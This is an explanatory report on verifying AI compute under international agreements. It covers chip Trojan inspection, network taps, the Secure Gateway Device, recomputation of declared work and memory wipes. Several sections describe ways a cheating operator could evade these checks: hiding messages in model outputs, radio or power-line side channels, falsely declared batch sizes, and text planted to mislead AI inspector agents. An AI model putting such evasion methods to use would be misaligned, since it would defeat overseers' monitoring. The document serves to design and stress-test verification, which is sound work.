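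Designers can arrange a chip's layout to make it harder for a hostile foundry to add malicious circuits, called Trojans. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested such defences against four Trojans, on more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs. All of the defences left gaps, and some were completely ineffective. The result is seven years old, but anyone relying on newer defences would need evidence that they close those gaps.

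The most direct check is to open the chip. Technicians remove it from its package, strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the layout. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues published a complete set of such images for four chips with progressively smaller features. Their early evidence suggested that feature size affects how well the method detects Trojans. All About Circuits reported that the team hoped a better algorithm would improve detection on the chip that had caused difficulty. It also reported that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

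Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain that the 2023 study could not separate the effect of small features from the effects of poorer images and of how the Trojans were inserted. A better microscope would help if poor images are the cause, but better equipment may not be enough if the cells themselves become harder to tell apart as they shrink. This matters for AI because an H100 has much finer features than any of the four chips.

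The software also has to recognise wiring from different factories. In *SAMSEM*, Paar, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note that such checks usually need tuning for each manufacturing process, and they developed a general method for tracing the metal lines in chip images. With a method that works across processes, inspectors would not have to retune the software for each new generation of accelerators.

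### How many chips to destroy

Imaging ruins the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. By the sampling formula from the first section, a 95% chance of finding a Trojan in a batch of 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, requires the following sacrifice:

| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to open | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| all 100,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 300 | $9 million |
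| 100 | about 2,950 | $89 million |
| 10 | about 25,900 | $780 million |
| 1 | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

(The last three rows allow for the fact that inspectors never draw the same chip twice, which matters when they open a large part of the batch.)

Sampling therefore works well against the danger that worries Ansari most, a backdoor in every chip of a production run. Opening 300 chips would use up 0.3% of the batch, and imaging them would add to the cost. These figures assume that the images always reveal the Trojan. If imaging cannot detect a certain kind of change, such as different dopants, opening more chips does not help.

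Sampling fails when a cheater needs to alter only one chip. A single altered guarantee processor could defeat the count for a whole training run, as could one stolen key. An altered accelerator that misreports its own work, by contrast, hides only 0.001% of what 100,000 accelerators compute. Designers could make sampling more useful by requiring many guarantee processors to confirm each total. If cheating then required 100 altered chips, inspectors would need to open about 2,950 chips instead of 95,000.

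A buyer who opens one chip and installs another learns little about the installed chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a cryptography workshop, looks for a shared quality check that does not rely on the manufacturer's honesty. For a treaty, the manufacturer would have to deliver the whole batch before anyone drew the sample, and the two sides would have to draw it together. The remaining chips would need seals or guards until installation, because someone could still swap one after the inspection.

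### Production under observation

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis et al., 2021) describes a patented method that builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from measurements the factory takes during production and compares it with one built from the design. Inspectors would therefore not have to destroy finished chips. But a dishonest factory could supply false measurements, so inspectors would need to control or check the instruments.

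Aarne and Petrie outline a system of this kind for guarantee processors. An international body would lock the manufacturing machines to one approved design, and making a different chip would require permission from the body's representative. Staff would watch on site. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and a random sample would be fully imaged.

To get a backdoor past the checks, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, add the backdoor to particular batches, and rig the random assignment so that those batches went to a testing facility the attacker controlled. Even then, the final sample would have to miss the altered chips, or imaging would have to miss the backdoor. If an attacker had a 50% chance of passing each of four independent checks, the chance of passing all four would be about 6%. One bribed official who controlled two of the checks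 would raise it to 25%, so the people who choose the samples should not also run the machines or the microscopes.

The most thorough study of the question, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It follows the threats from design through manufacturing, evaluates the existing countermeasures, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. The table of entry points suggests why one technique isn't enough: imaging misses a Trojan in the design, a review of the design misses a substitute die, and neither reliably catches altered dopants.

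Such tiers would favour small, simple security chips. A root of trust or a guarantee processor with an open design and larger features would be much easier to image than an H100, but a processor with larger features might be too slow to keep up with an accelerator's traffic. The H100 itself would receive weaker checks, so the security chip would have to detect false information from it.

### When the design is secret

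Inspectors need to see a chip's design to check the chip against it, but chip companies guard their designs closely because a complete layout would help competitors copy the product and attackers find its weaknesses. Foundries also have secrets, such as the recipes for their manufacturing processes, and factory measurements could expose them.

Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving ways to share data. A neutral laboratory could hold the layout, examine the sampled chips and report only whether they match. However, both states would have to trust the laboratory's staff and computers, and its collection of valuable chip designs would attract spies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms, but nobody has yet demonstrated an inspection that protects such secrets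 on an advanced AI chip.

Publishing the design removes the need for a secret comparison. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open-source hardware with imaging, so that people can check a secure chip without trusting its manufacturer. This is realistic for a design like OpenTitan's, but Nvidia has little reason to publish the layout of its main product. Publishing the layout also would not reveal the foundry's process.

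Negotiators could also ask for less than a "trusted chip". CSIS's *Trusted Chips* argues that the phrase means different things to different parties and recommends agreeing on specific objectives. A state might accept an unexamined accelerator if it only needs to verify how much data leaves the building, because equipment outside the accelerator can measure that.

Some designs avoid the problem of checking the silicon. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which guards and inspectors confirm that the equipment is wired and installed correctly, without inspecting the chips in depth. Cankaya and colleagues go further and remove the need for any processor that both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors to check the other's, and simple optical parts split the light in a cable so that both sides can see the same signal.

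## Recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster

A cluster is useful to its owner only if instructions can reach it and results can leave it, and both normally travel through cables. A verifier can therefore record the traffic on the cables without modifying the chips. Much of the research on verification in 2026 used network taps to do this.

Operators can add taps to existing data centers. A mechanism inside the chip would require a new generation of accelerators, which takes years to develop, and the millions of older chips would still lack it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for equipment that operators could install within weeks or months, that comes from existing supply chains, and that costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the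 hardware it monitors.

Taps also avoid having to prove that a chip contains no Trojan. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, notes that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. With taps, each side can check the other's processors instead. Harack and colleagues had described a similar arrangement in 2025, in which simple devices in the data centers would record evidence and a separate, jointly verified facility would examine it in private.

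### From the fiber to the audit

Optical fiber carries data as rapid changes in light. A passive splitter diverts a small part of that light, commonly 5 or 10%, into a second fiber that leads to recording equipment, and the rest continues to its destination. In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or software, so inspectors can check it far more easily than a chip. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the recording equipment from sending anything back.

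The second fiber leads to a device that turns the light into bits, divides the data into blocks and computes a hash of each block. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover stores the data. Because the hashes are commitments, the prover cannot change the data later without being detected. Later, the verifier picks blocks at random, and the prover must submit the data for those blocks to a closed facility. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, recompute the work to check it and report only the result.

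The hashes take up very little space. A full 400 Gb/s link carries 50 gigabytes a second, so with one 32-byte hash per gigabyte:

50 GB × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.3 petabytes of data a day

4.3 million blocks × 32 bytes ≈ 140 megabytes of hashes a day

A year of hashes would fit on a memory stick, but the prover has much more data to store. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the amount for a data center with 100,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Chat services often send each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, which brings the total to 40 gigabytes a second. One 400 Gb/s link could carry that. A year of this traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Compressing the data, or storing the tokens without their wrappers, would reduce the amount considerably.

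Block size is a compromise. Very small blocks produce a burdensome volume of hashes. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets a second, and hashing each one would produce 19 gigabytes of hashes a second. Small blocks also let the verifier guess their contents. If each block held one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and use the results to read the prover's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single fast hashing chip could work out sequences of up to about seven plausible tokens within a month, and they recommend at least ten tokens per block.

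Very large blocks make audits slow. With one hash a month, the verifier would have to recheck a whole month of work to test that hash. A one-gigabyte block would hold about five million tokens, which one GPU working at the assumed speed could reproduce in 42 minutes.

The prover must also be able to reproduce each block bit for bit. Network software wraps data in headers, which contain addresses and sequence numbers, and normally discards the headers on arrival. If the hashes covered the headers, the prover would have to store them too, so the usual proposal is to hash only the contents.

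Even an honest prover will sometimes fail the test, because a single bit flipped by a hardware fault changes the whole hash. *A system overview* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation. But if the prover could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, cheating would carry little risk. The two sides would need to measure how often innocent errors occur and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. The working paper does not yet propose a procedure for this and asks arms control experts for suggestions.

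### The Secure Gateway Device

An auditor who checks only the hashed contents of the traffic would miss covert channels, which hide information in other features of the traffic. For example, when a computer opens a connection, it chooses a port number, which helps to direct the replies. In a data center, it typically has about 28,000 to choose from, so each choice could carry almost 15 bits of hidden information. The prover could also hide a message in the intervals between packets or in properties of the light that the tap does not measure.

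Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove such channels. Their April 2026 paper, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, places the device where traffic enters and leaves the data center. At this point the operator has usually removed the encryption that protects data on the internet.

The device overwrites every header field that the sender could choose freely. It can fill some fields with zeros, but others have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. Either the prover or the verifier could hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's own equipment picks a number and sends the other side a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the sides reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ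 and 0 where they agree. Neither side can steer the result, because each has committed to its number before seeing the other's. The device prepares these numbers in bulk to avoid delaying packets. It also keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right connection.

The device then removes the timing signals by holding incoming packets briefly, for instance for 10 milliseconds, and forwarding them on a fixed schedule. It also converts the light into bits and generates new light, which removes patterns hidden in the original light. A 10-millisecond delay hardly matters to someone chatting with a model, which may take that long or longer to produce each token.

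Each side distrusts processors made by the other, so the design puts splitters on the fibers between the processors to give both sides a copy of the traffic. For example, the verifier may supply the processor that computes the hashes. The prover receives a copy of everything this processor sends to the verifier and recomputes the hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else. The processor could still send information through the timing of the hashes, so they pass through a second timing device, which the prover controls and the verifier monitors through another splitter.

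Some covert channels remain. On a 100 Gb/s link, the number of packets released in each 10-millisecond window could carry about 19 bits, or 1.9 kilobits a second. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more, so Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the number and the order. The prover could also send data by interrupting an answer at a chosen word and blaming a hardware failure. A group of 200,000 GPUs normally has about 96 failures a day, so matching that rate would convey only around a kilobit a day.

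The largest remaining channel is the text that the models produce. A verifier who recomputes an answer has to tolerate small differences, because rounding errors can change which token a model picks. Within that tolerance, a cheating prover can choose tokens that spell out a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Rinberg and others, put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. A data center with 200,000 GPUs could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully occupied answering requests and that the cheater controls all the answers. But even 1% of that rate would far exceed the capacity of the other remaining channels. More exact recomputation would reduce the leak. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the gateway could add just enough noise to the model's token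 probabilities to mask the rounding errors.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* centers its design on limiting this channel through recomputation. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the prover must show how well a permitted computation predicts it from the recorded inputs. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message in the output.

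The Secure Gateway Device does little to control incoming messages, because users' requests are free text and rewriting them could change their meaning. A prover could therefore hide instructions in ordinary requests and start a forbidden job. The device makes it hard to get a large result out, such as the weights of a secretly trained model, but a short, valuable answer might still get out through a very small channel.

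So far the device exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the example data center would need 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned headers at 100 gigabits a second with programmable network switches, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstrator to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the engineers' time. The demonstrator would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server.

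Financial regulators and stock exchanges already rely on similar equipment. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of devices that record and time-stamp trading traffic, in a business where some traders try to hide what they do. Unlike an exchange, which controls the place where it records, a verifier would have to protect its equipment inside a rival's building.

### Hashing at full speed

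The hashing device has to keep up with the link, because any packet it misses leaves a gap in the record. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design tested whether a server with a 32-core AMD processor and a 400 Gb/s network card could keep up with traffic from a second machine. The engineers varied the packet size and the number of threads (parallel streams of work on the processor) and compared several hash functions.

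| Packet size | Which functions kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | none |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 4,096 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 9,000 bytes | SipHash, AES-GMAC and BLAKE3 |

With 64-byte packets, the hashing fell behind even though the second machine could not fill the link. The fastest version of SipHash exceeded 400 Gb/s at every packet size when the data was already in the server's memory, so much of the difficulty with small packets lies in receiving and sorting them. Data centers often use 9,000-byte packets for large transfers, so the bottom row of the table is more relevant to AI than the top one.

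Amodo also tried hashing on the network card, an Nvidia BlueField-3, which would have been cheaper than using a whole server. The card's processor cores were too slow. Its encryption circuits reached only about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

The two fast functions, SipHash and AES-GMAC, may not suit a treaty because they mix a secret key into every fingerprint. Amodo sees a possible advantage in this, since only the verifier's device could then produce a valid fingerprint. But in the Secure Gateway Device, the prover has to recompute the fingerprints to confirm that nothing else is leaving, so it would need the key too. Neither function is designed to stop someone who knows the key from constructing false data with the same fingerprint. BLAKE3 avoids this problem because it needs no secret key, but in Amodo's tests it kept up only with the largest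 packets.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, may be able to run a suitable function at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a published circuit for SHA-3, another function without a secret key, would process about 410 Gb/s and occupy 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. An FPGA is also harder to sabotage at the factory, because the manufacturer does not know what circuit the buyer will load. Amodo plans to build an FPGA prototype. It doubts that a full server on every link would be acceptable where a verifier has to cover more than 10,000 links, and expects some verification plans to need FPGAs or custom chips.

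### At the boundary or between the servers

How many links the verifier has to cover depends on where it puts the taps. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compared the options in April 2026. The estimates cover only the parts:

| Location | What a tap can record | Cost, as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | requests, answers and administrators' commands | under 0.01% |
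| Links to storage | datasets and models that the accelerators load or save | about 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | samples of the calculations in progress | about 0.2–1.5% |

Taps at the boundary are cheap because little data crosses it. A unit of 256 H100s serving a language model sends out about 0.77 Gb/s. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gb/s, which two 400 Gb/s links could carry. Cankaya assumes 100 times as much traffic, in case other uses of the boundary exceed this estimate, and estimates that the equipment would cost $885,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with about 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion.

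The taps at the boundary must be reliable because they receive and resend all the traffic. If one fails, the servers behind it lose their connection. Cankaya estimates that a single unit of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 a day.

Far more data passes between accelerators. The links that connect one such unit to the others can carry 204,800 Gb/s, more than 250,000 times what the unit sends across the boundary. Storing all of it is infeasible, so Cankaya proposes sampling it. Each link gets a splitter, and an optical switch sends the light from one of 256 links, chosen at random, to the recording device. The prover cannot tell which link the verifier is recording. Even a 0.01% sample amounts to about 20 Gb/s.

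A small sample of traffic can reveal a lot because the numbers that accelerators exchange are practically unique to one computation. If the prover labels these numbers with their job and step, the verifier can repeat that step and check whether it produces the same numbers. As with false records, a few hundred random samples would probably expose an undeclared job that produced 1% of the traffic. Baker and colleagues also suggest logging random samples, but caution that taps farther from the accelerators capture less of the work.

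The range of 0.2–1.5% covers only taps on the optical links between accelerators. Storage taps, guards and inspections cost extra. The low figure is for links between large units, where about $25,000 of equipment would monitor a unit costing $12 million. The high figure includes replacing optical parts deeper inside the unit. For a data center like Colossus 1, the range is roughly $19 million to $140 million.

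Splitters do not suit every optical link. Many short links inside a unit, and the links within Google's TPU clusters, use a type of fiber with little light to spare. Even among suitable links, losing a tenth of the light to a splitter would make some of the weaker ones fail more often, and a brief failure can interrupt a training run that spans thousands of accelerators.

Copper cables are a bigger obstacle because a passive splitter does not work on them. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack through copper, and a planned successor, the NVL576, will be much larger. Before a verifier could copy this traffic, the makers of the switches or signal boosters would have to change their chips, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year before production could start. He also expects that a single NVL576 rack could train a model comparable to those at the frontier when he wrote, and none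 of the traffic between its accelerators would cross an optical tap. In Google's clusters, more than 9,000 TPUs can work together before their traffic reaches a link that is easy to tap. In such cases, the verifier would depend on the taps at the boundary and on the storage links.

Manufacturing the optical switches would also take time. The sampling scheme needs one switch for every 256 accelerators. Cankaya gives a projection of the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide in 2027, which would require about 390,000 switches. In one forecast he cites, manufacturers make just over 50,000 a year by 2029, though more recent forecasts are higher. He therefore suggests installing taps at the boundary first, adding them to the storage links within about a year, and extending them to the links between accelerators over several years. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*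 describes taps as related to, but more involved than, capping the bandwidth between accelerators without recording what they exchange.

### When the internal traffic is encrypted

The taps can still work when data inside the data center is encrypted in the ordinary way. The device can hash the encrypted data, and the operator can keep the keys and give them to the audit facility after the connection closes. If the prover could choose the keys freely, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys jointly, as with the random numbers in the Secure Gateway Device.

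Confidential computing is harder to reconcile with taps, because it is designed to keep encryption keys from the operator. The protected hardware creates a key for each session and discards it afterward. Neither the prover nor the manufacturer can then decrypt the recording, so the verifier would have a hash of data that nobody could explain. Nvidia is extending this kind of encryption to more of its links, while Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the connections between their accelerators, according to Cankaya.

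One solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted, but this weakens the protection of customers' data against a dishonest operator. Cankaya replies that taps at the boundary would expose an operator who tried to send the data out. That would be enough for some customers, but they would have to rely on guards, inspectors and the audit facility for protection that the chip is now meant to provide by itself. Another solution is an active tap that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, which adds complexity and delay.

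Taps can also conflict with the encryption used to protect models from theft. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports possible conflicts between taps and the requirements for encrypted network traffic at Security Level 5, the level meant to protect models from the most capable states. Encryption also limits how far a verifier can combine mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues would use encrypted links to confirm how a cluster is connected, but a tap on those links would record unreadable data.

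### Ways around the taps

Taps are useful only if nearly all communication passes through them. A prover with full control of its building could try to send data by other routes, for example by radio or along the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these side channels and ways to block them in existing data centers, including the case of a state that hides transmitters inside its servers.

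| Route | Fastest rate that the survey gives | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300,000 bits a second at close range, from ordinary memory chips | metal enclosure and jamming |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits a second over 0.7 meters | metal enclosure |
| Sound in solid metal | 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel | gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Power cables | several million bits a second with hidden equipment | filters and added noise |
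| Cooling water | hundreds of thousands of bits a second or more (estimate) | a break in the water column |
| Extra signals in optical fiber | millions of bits a second (estimate) | receiving the light and sending it again |

The two figures for sound come from laboratory demonstrations with equipment designed for the purpose. The radio signal came from standard memory chips and still carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall 15 cm thick. A month earlier, Cankaya had put the fastest radio leak from memory at about 1,000 bits a second over three meters and judged such channels a negligible risk in data centers with basic defenses. The two radio figures are not directly comparable because the distances differ, but the gap suggests that researchers do not yet have a good idea of how large the problem is.

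MIRI does not try to stop every bit. It aims to reduce the total to a few kilobits a second, because slow channels are nearly useless for joining accelerators into a training run. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to copy. A well-known formula in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the maximum rate of any channel:

maximum rate = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

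B is the width of the frequency band, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. A channel one gigahertz wide could carry a billion bits a second if the signal were as strong as the noise. To limit the channel to 1,000 bits a second, the verifier has to keep the signal below about a millionth of the noise.

The defenses weaken the signal and add noise. In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds a group of eight racks, and cables, air and water enter through passages with at least two right-angled bends, which weakens any signal that escapes. Inside the enclosure, the verifier's jammer produces random radio noise. The verifier's sensors can subtract this noise and check what is left, but the prover can't because it doesn't know what noise the jammer is sending. If the prover transmits loudly enough to be heard over the jammer, the sensors detect it.

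Other measures are simpler. The cooling water falls through air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals and leaves no place to hide a cable. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills through the floor. Inspectors arrive unannounced to look for antennas and other parts that don't belong in a server. MIRI assumes that the prover wants to avoid being caught, so the discovery of one transmitter would make the whole attempt fail.

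MIRI estimates that the parts for each group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide because manufacturers build suitable power filters mostly by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in bulk. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking apart ten racks at $4 million each could destroy $40 million of equipment, and MIRI is not sure that even this would expose the best-hidden devices.

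The power cables are also a technical weak point, because commercial filters have to let through the low frequencies that carry the power. According to MIRI, the 64 cables of one group could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits of data a second at those frequencies. It expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable, but nobody has tested the arrangement in a data center. The whole survey took three weeks, and MIRI recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and have experts attack it before they trust it.

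The tolerance of a few kilobits a second also needs more scrutiny. At 16 bits per token, 5 kilobits a second is enough for about 27 million tokens a day, so a hidden model could still send out a lot of text. A data center with 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 of these eight-rack groups, and if each leaked 5 kilobits a second to a receiver elsewhere in the building, the total would be around 870 kilobits a second. At that rate, copying the model with 70 billion parameters would take about a week. The prover would also have to get the data out of the building, so the outer walls need their own defenses.

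A cheater would probably not use radio or sound while it is easier to hide data in the models' own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that model outputs could carry 40 megabits of hidden messages a second, which is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits a second in MIRI's example. Expensive enclosures would add little security until verifiers can reduce the amount of data that outputs can hide.

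## Recomputing declared work and wiping memory

Network taps give the verifier a list of hashes, which do not show whether the work behind them was allowed. To find that out, someone has to open a sample of the records and repeat the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI working paper behind much of the research on taps, gives a detailed plan for doing this between rival states. The paper is a draft, and nobody has built the system it describes.

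### From declaration to verdict

Suppose a data center answers customers' questions with a model that both governments have approved. The operator, as the prover, keeps a manifest that lists what its machines did and links each job to the hashes from the taps. The verifier may receive a public version with broad labels, such as "answer to a request" for one range of hashes and "file download" for another. The private version contains the text itself and can also include some of the intermediate numbers the model computed for each answer.

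The verifier sends its random choice of hashes over a one-way fiber link to the closed audit facility, which is inside the prover's data center so that confidential data never leaves the building. The sending end of the link has no light sensor, the receiving end has no laser, and the prover monitors the link through splitters to confirm that nothing comes back.

The prover then supplies the data that produced those hashes, the matching manifest entries, and the settings needed to repeat the work. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the prover fails the check at once.

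The facility contains at least three small clusters with no outside network connection. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply one, built from different parts and running different software. Splitters send the same inputs to every cluster. Each cluster checks the hashes, reconstructs the request and its answer, and runs the declared model again to see whether it gives the same answer. It then checks whether the agreement allows this model and this use.

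Any machine fast enough to run a large model is too complex for even its owner to secure completely. Each party therefore has ordinary accelerators repeat the calculation, and uses a small, simple computer to hold the prover's recorded answer and compare it with the result. The accelerators never receive the recorded answer, so a compromised one cannot copy it and has to do the calculation.

A result leaves the facility only if all three clusters agree. By default, the result lists only the hashes that passed or identifies the hashes of suspicious data. If the clusters disagree, the parties investigate. But the verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to signal one bit of the prover's secrets, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

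It is easy to decide yes or no when a rule is exact, such as a requirement that the model be on an approved list. Deciding whether a model's answer helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. For such questions, *A system overview* proposes AI "inspector agents" that read the records inside the facility. A cheater could plant text in the records to mislead these agents, and how well they would resist is an open question.

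### Correct records and complete records

If 2% of the records are false, the sampling formula gives 200 random checks about a 98% chance of exposing at least one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computing power needed for 3,200 checks a day, enough for a 96% chance of detection if only 0.1% of the records are false. For requests of average length and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, three server CPUs could do the arithmetic. Imitating an accelerator's rounding exactly would take at least ten times as many, or about 30 CPUs. With ten times as many checks and much longer requests, the total would be around 2,750 CPUs, which is still small compared with a data center of 200,000 GPUs.

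All these checks test whether the prover did the declared work as declared (correctness), but they don't establish that it did nothing else (completeness). A data center could spend 60% of its time on declared requests and the rest on a secret training run, and every declared record could still be true and pass.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analysed a verifier that has a power meter and the prover's declarations of its work. Once the verifier had checked the number format of the declared work, repeating that work hardly reduced the maximum amount of work the prover could hide.

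The MIRI design relies on the taps to check that all work has been declared. Declared work should account for nearly all the data leaving a group of servers, so the results of a secret job would be unexplained. But a secret job can run for weeks without sending anything out, so the design adds optional checks of what the machines hold in memory and compares the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time.

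### Why the same input can give different outputs

Accelerators often give slightly different outputs for the same input, which makes the comparison harder. They store numbers with few digits and round after additions, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

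An accelerator splits long sums among many circuits. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip's generation, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). A different order can change how the numbers are rounded, and so change the result slightly. If this changes a single token, the rest of the answer may also be different.

Cankaya found that most of this variation is not random. When the chip model, software, number format and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different chips of the same model. The only exceptions came from routines in which circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These routines appeared only with some AI models whose weights had been compressed to integers.

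A verifier can reproduce an answer exactly if the prover records the chip model, the exact weights, how the AI model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one number per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary CPU, and tested it on parts of a model with 4 billion parameters. In one test on an A100, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers compared. It also matched one of Nvidia's two main libraries for matrix arithmetic in every test. With the other library, its results for one step on the H100 differed from the chip's in 37.9% of the numbers for an input of 100 tokens, typically in the last digit or two. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens.

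The program covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most frontier models work this way. When Cankaya ran several mixture-of-experts models repeatedly on real chips, all but one gave identical results each time.

In these tests, the number of other requests in the batch could change the output, but their content never did. With other software, the content can matter too. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. With one kind of 8-bit compression, the values shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A verifier would need the whole batch to repeat such work exactly.

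The prover could instead use routines that always add in the same order. According to Cankaya, the company Thinking Machines lost about 20% of its throughput this way, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 models. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integers give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on a CPU and a GPU. In a test with an image model, the integer version selected the same pixels as the ordinary version, although the scores differed by up to 0.049. The published speeds compare the system only with its own basic version, so how much slower it is than ordinary inference is not known.

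### What a tolerance hides

A verifier who cannot reproduce the rounding has to accept answers that are close enough. Cankaya tested what a cheater could hide within that tolerance by repeating work from one generation of Nvidia chip on another, with one setting declared falsely. The table shows the difference caused by the false setting, divided by the normal difference between the two chips. At a ratio near 1, the verifier cannot distinguish the false declaration from ordinary rounding.

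| Falsely declared setting | Ratio when reading the prompt | Ratio when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| compression format of the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| method of computing attention (how tokens relate to each other) | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| software routine, same compression format | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| number of chips sharing the model | 0.90 | not measured |

The result for batch size is the most worrying. An operator could declare batches of eight requests but process nine, using the extra one for a forbidden purpose, and a check with a tolerance would miss it.

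Exact recomputation would often catch the ninth request, because a different batch size usually changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size made no difference while the model was reading the prompt. Routines that always add in the same order round the same way at every batch size, so recomputing with them would not expose the extra request. An agreement could require routines whose rounding varies with batch size, but the prover would then have to record the batch size at every step.

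A tolerance also allows hidden messages in the model's answers, the largest remaining leak in the Secure Gateway Device. Statistical methods can limit this leak but not close it. *A system overview* says that one of them, DiFR, can determine with high confidence whether the declared model produced an answer.

A treaty would also need false-alarm rates, which Cankaya's ratios don't measure. If honest records failed one check in a thousand, 3,200 checks a day would produce about three false alarms. Exact recomputation should produce fewer, since only faults and wrongly recorded settings would cause a mismatch, but nobody has measured the rate in a working data center.

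### Filling the memory

A prover could keep a secret model in a server's memory between jobs, where recomputation cannot find it. To erase any such model, the verifier can make the prover fill all its memory with random-looking numbers that cannot be compressed. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions, with a short deadline for each answer. If every answer is correct and on time, almost all the memory must hold those numbers, leaving no room for a model. The prover can then reload its declared software and models through the tapped links.

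In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports early experiments by Amodo Design. Sending enough numbers to fill a rack of servers, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a 400 Gb/s link. Amodo's method sends only a short seed, from which the machines compute the numbers themselves.

But a prover that keeps the seed could delete some of the numbers and recompute them when asked. To prevent this, Amodo's method computes each number as a hash of earlier ones, so that recreating a deleted number takes many steps. The wipe is secure if:

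hashes possible before the deadline < hashes needed to recreate a number

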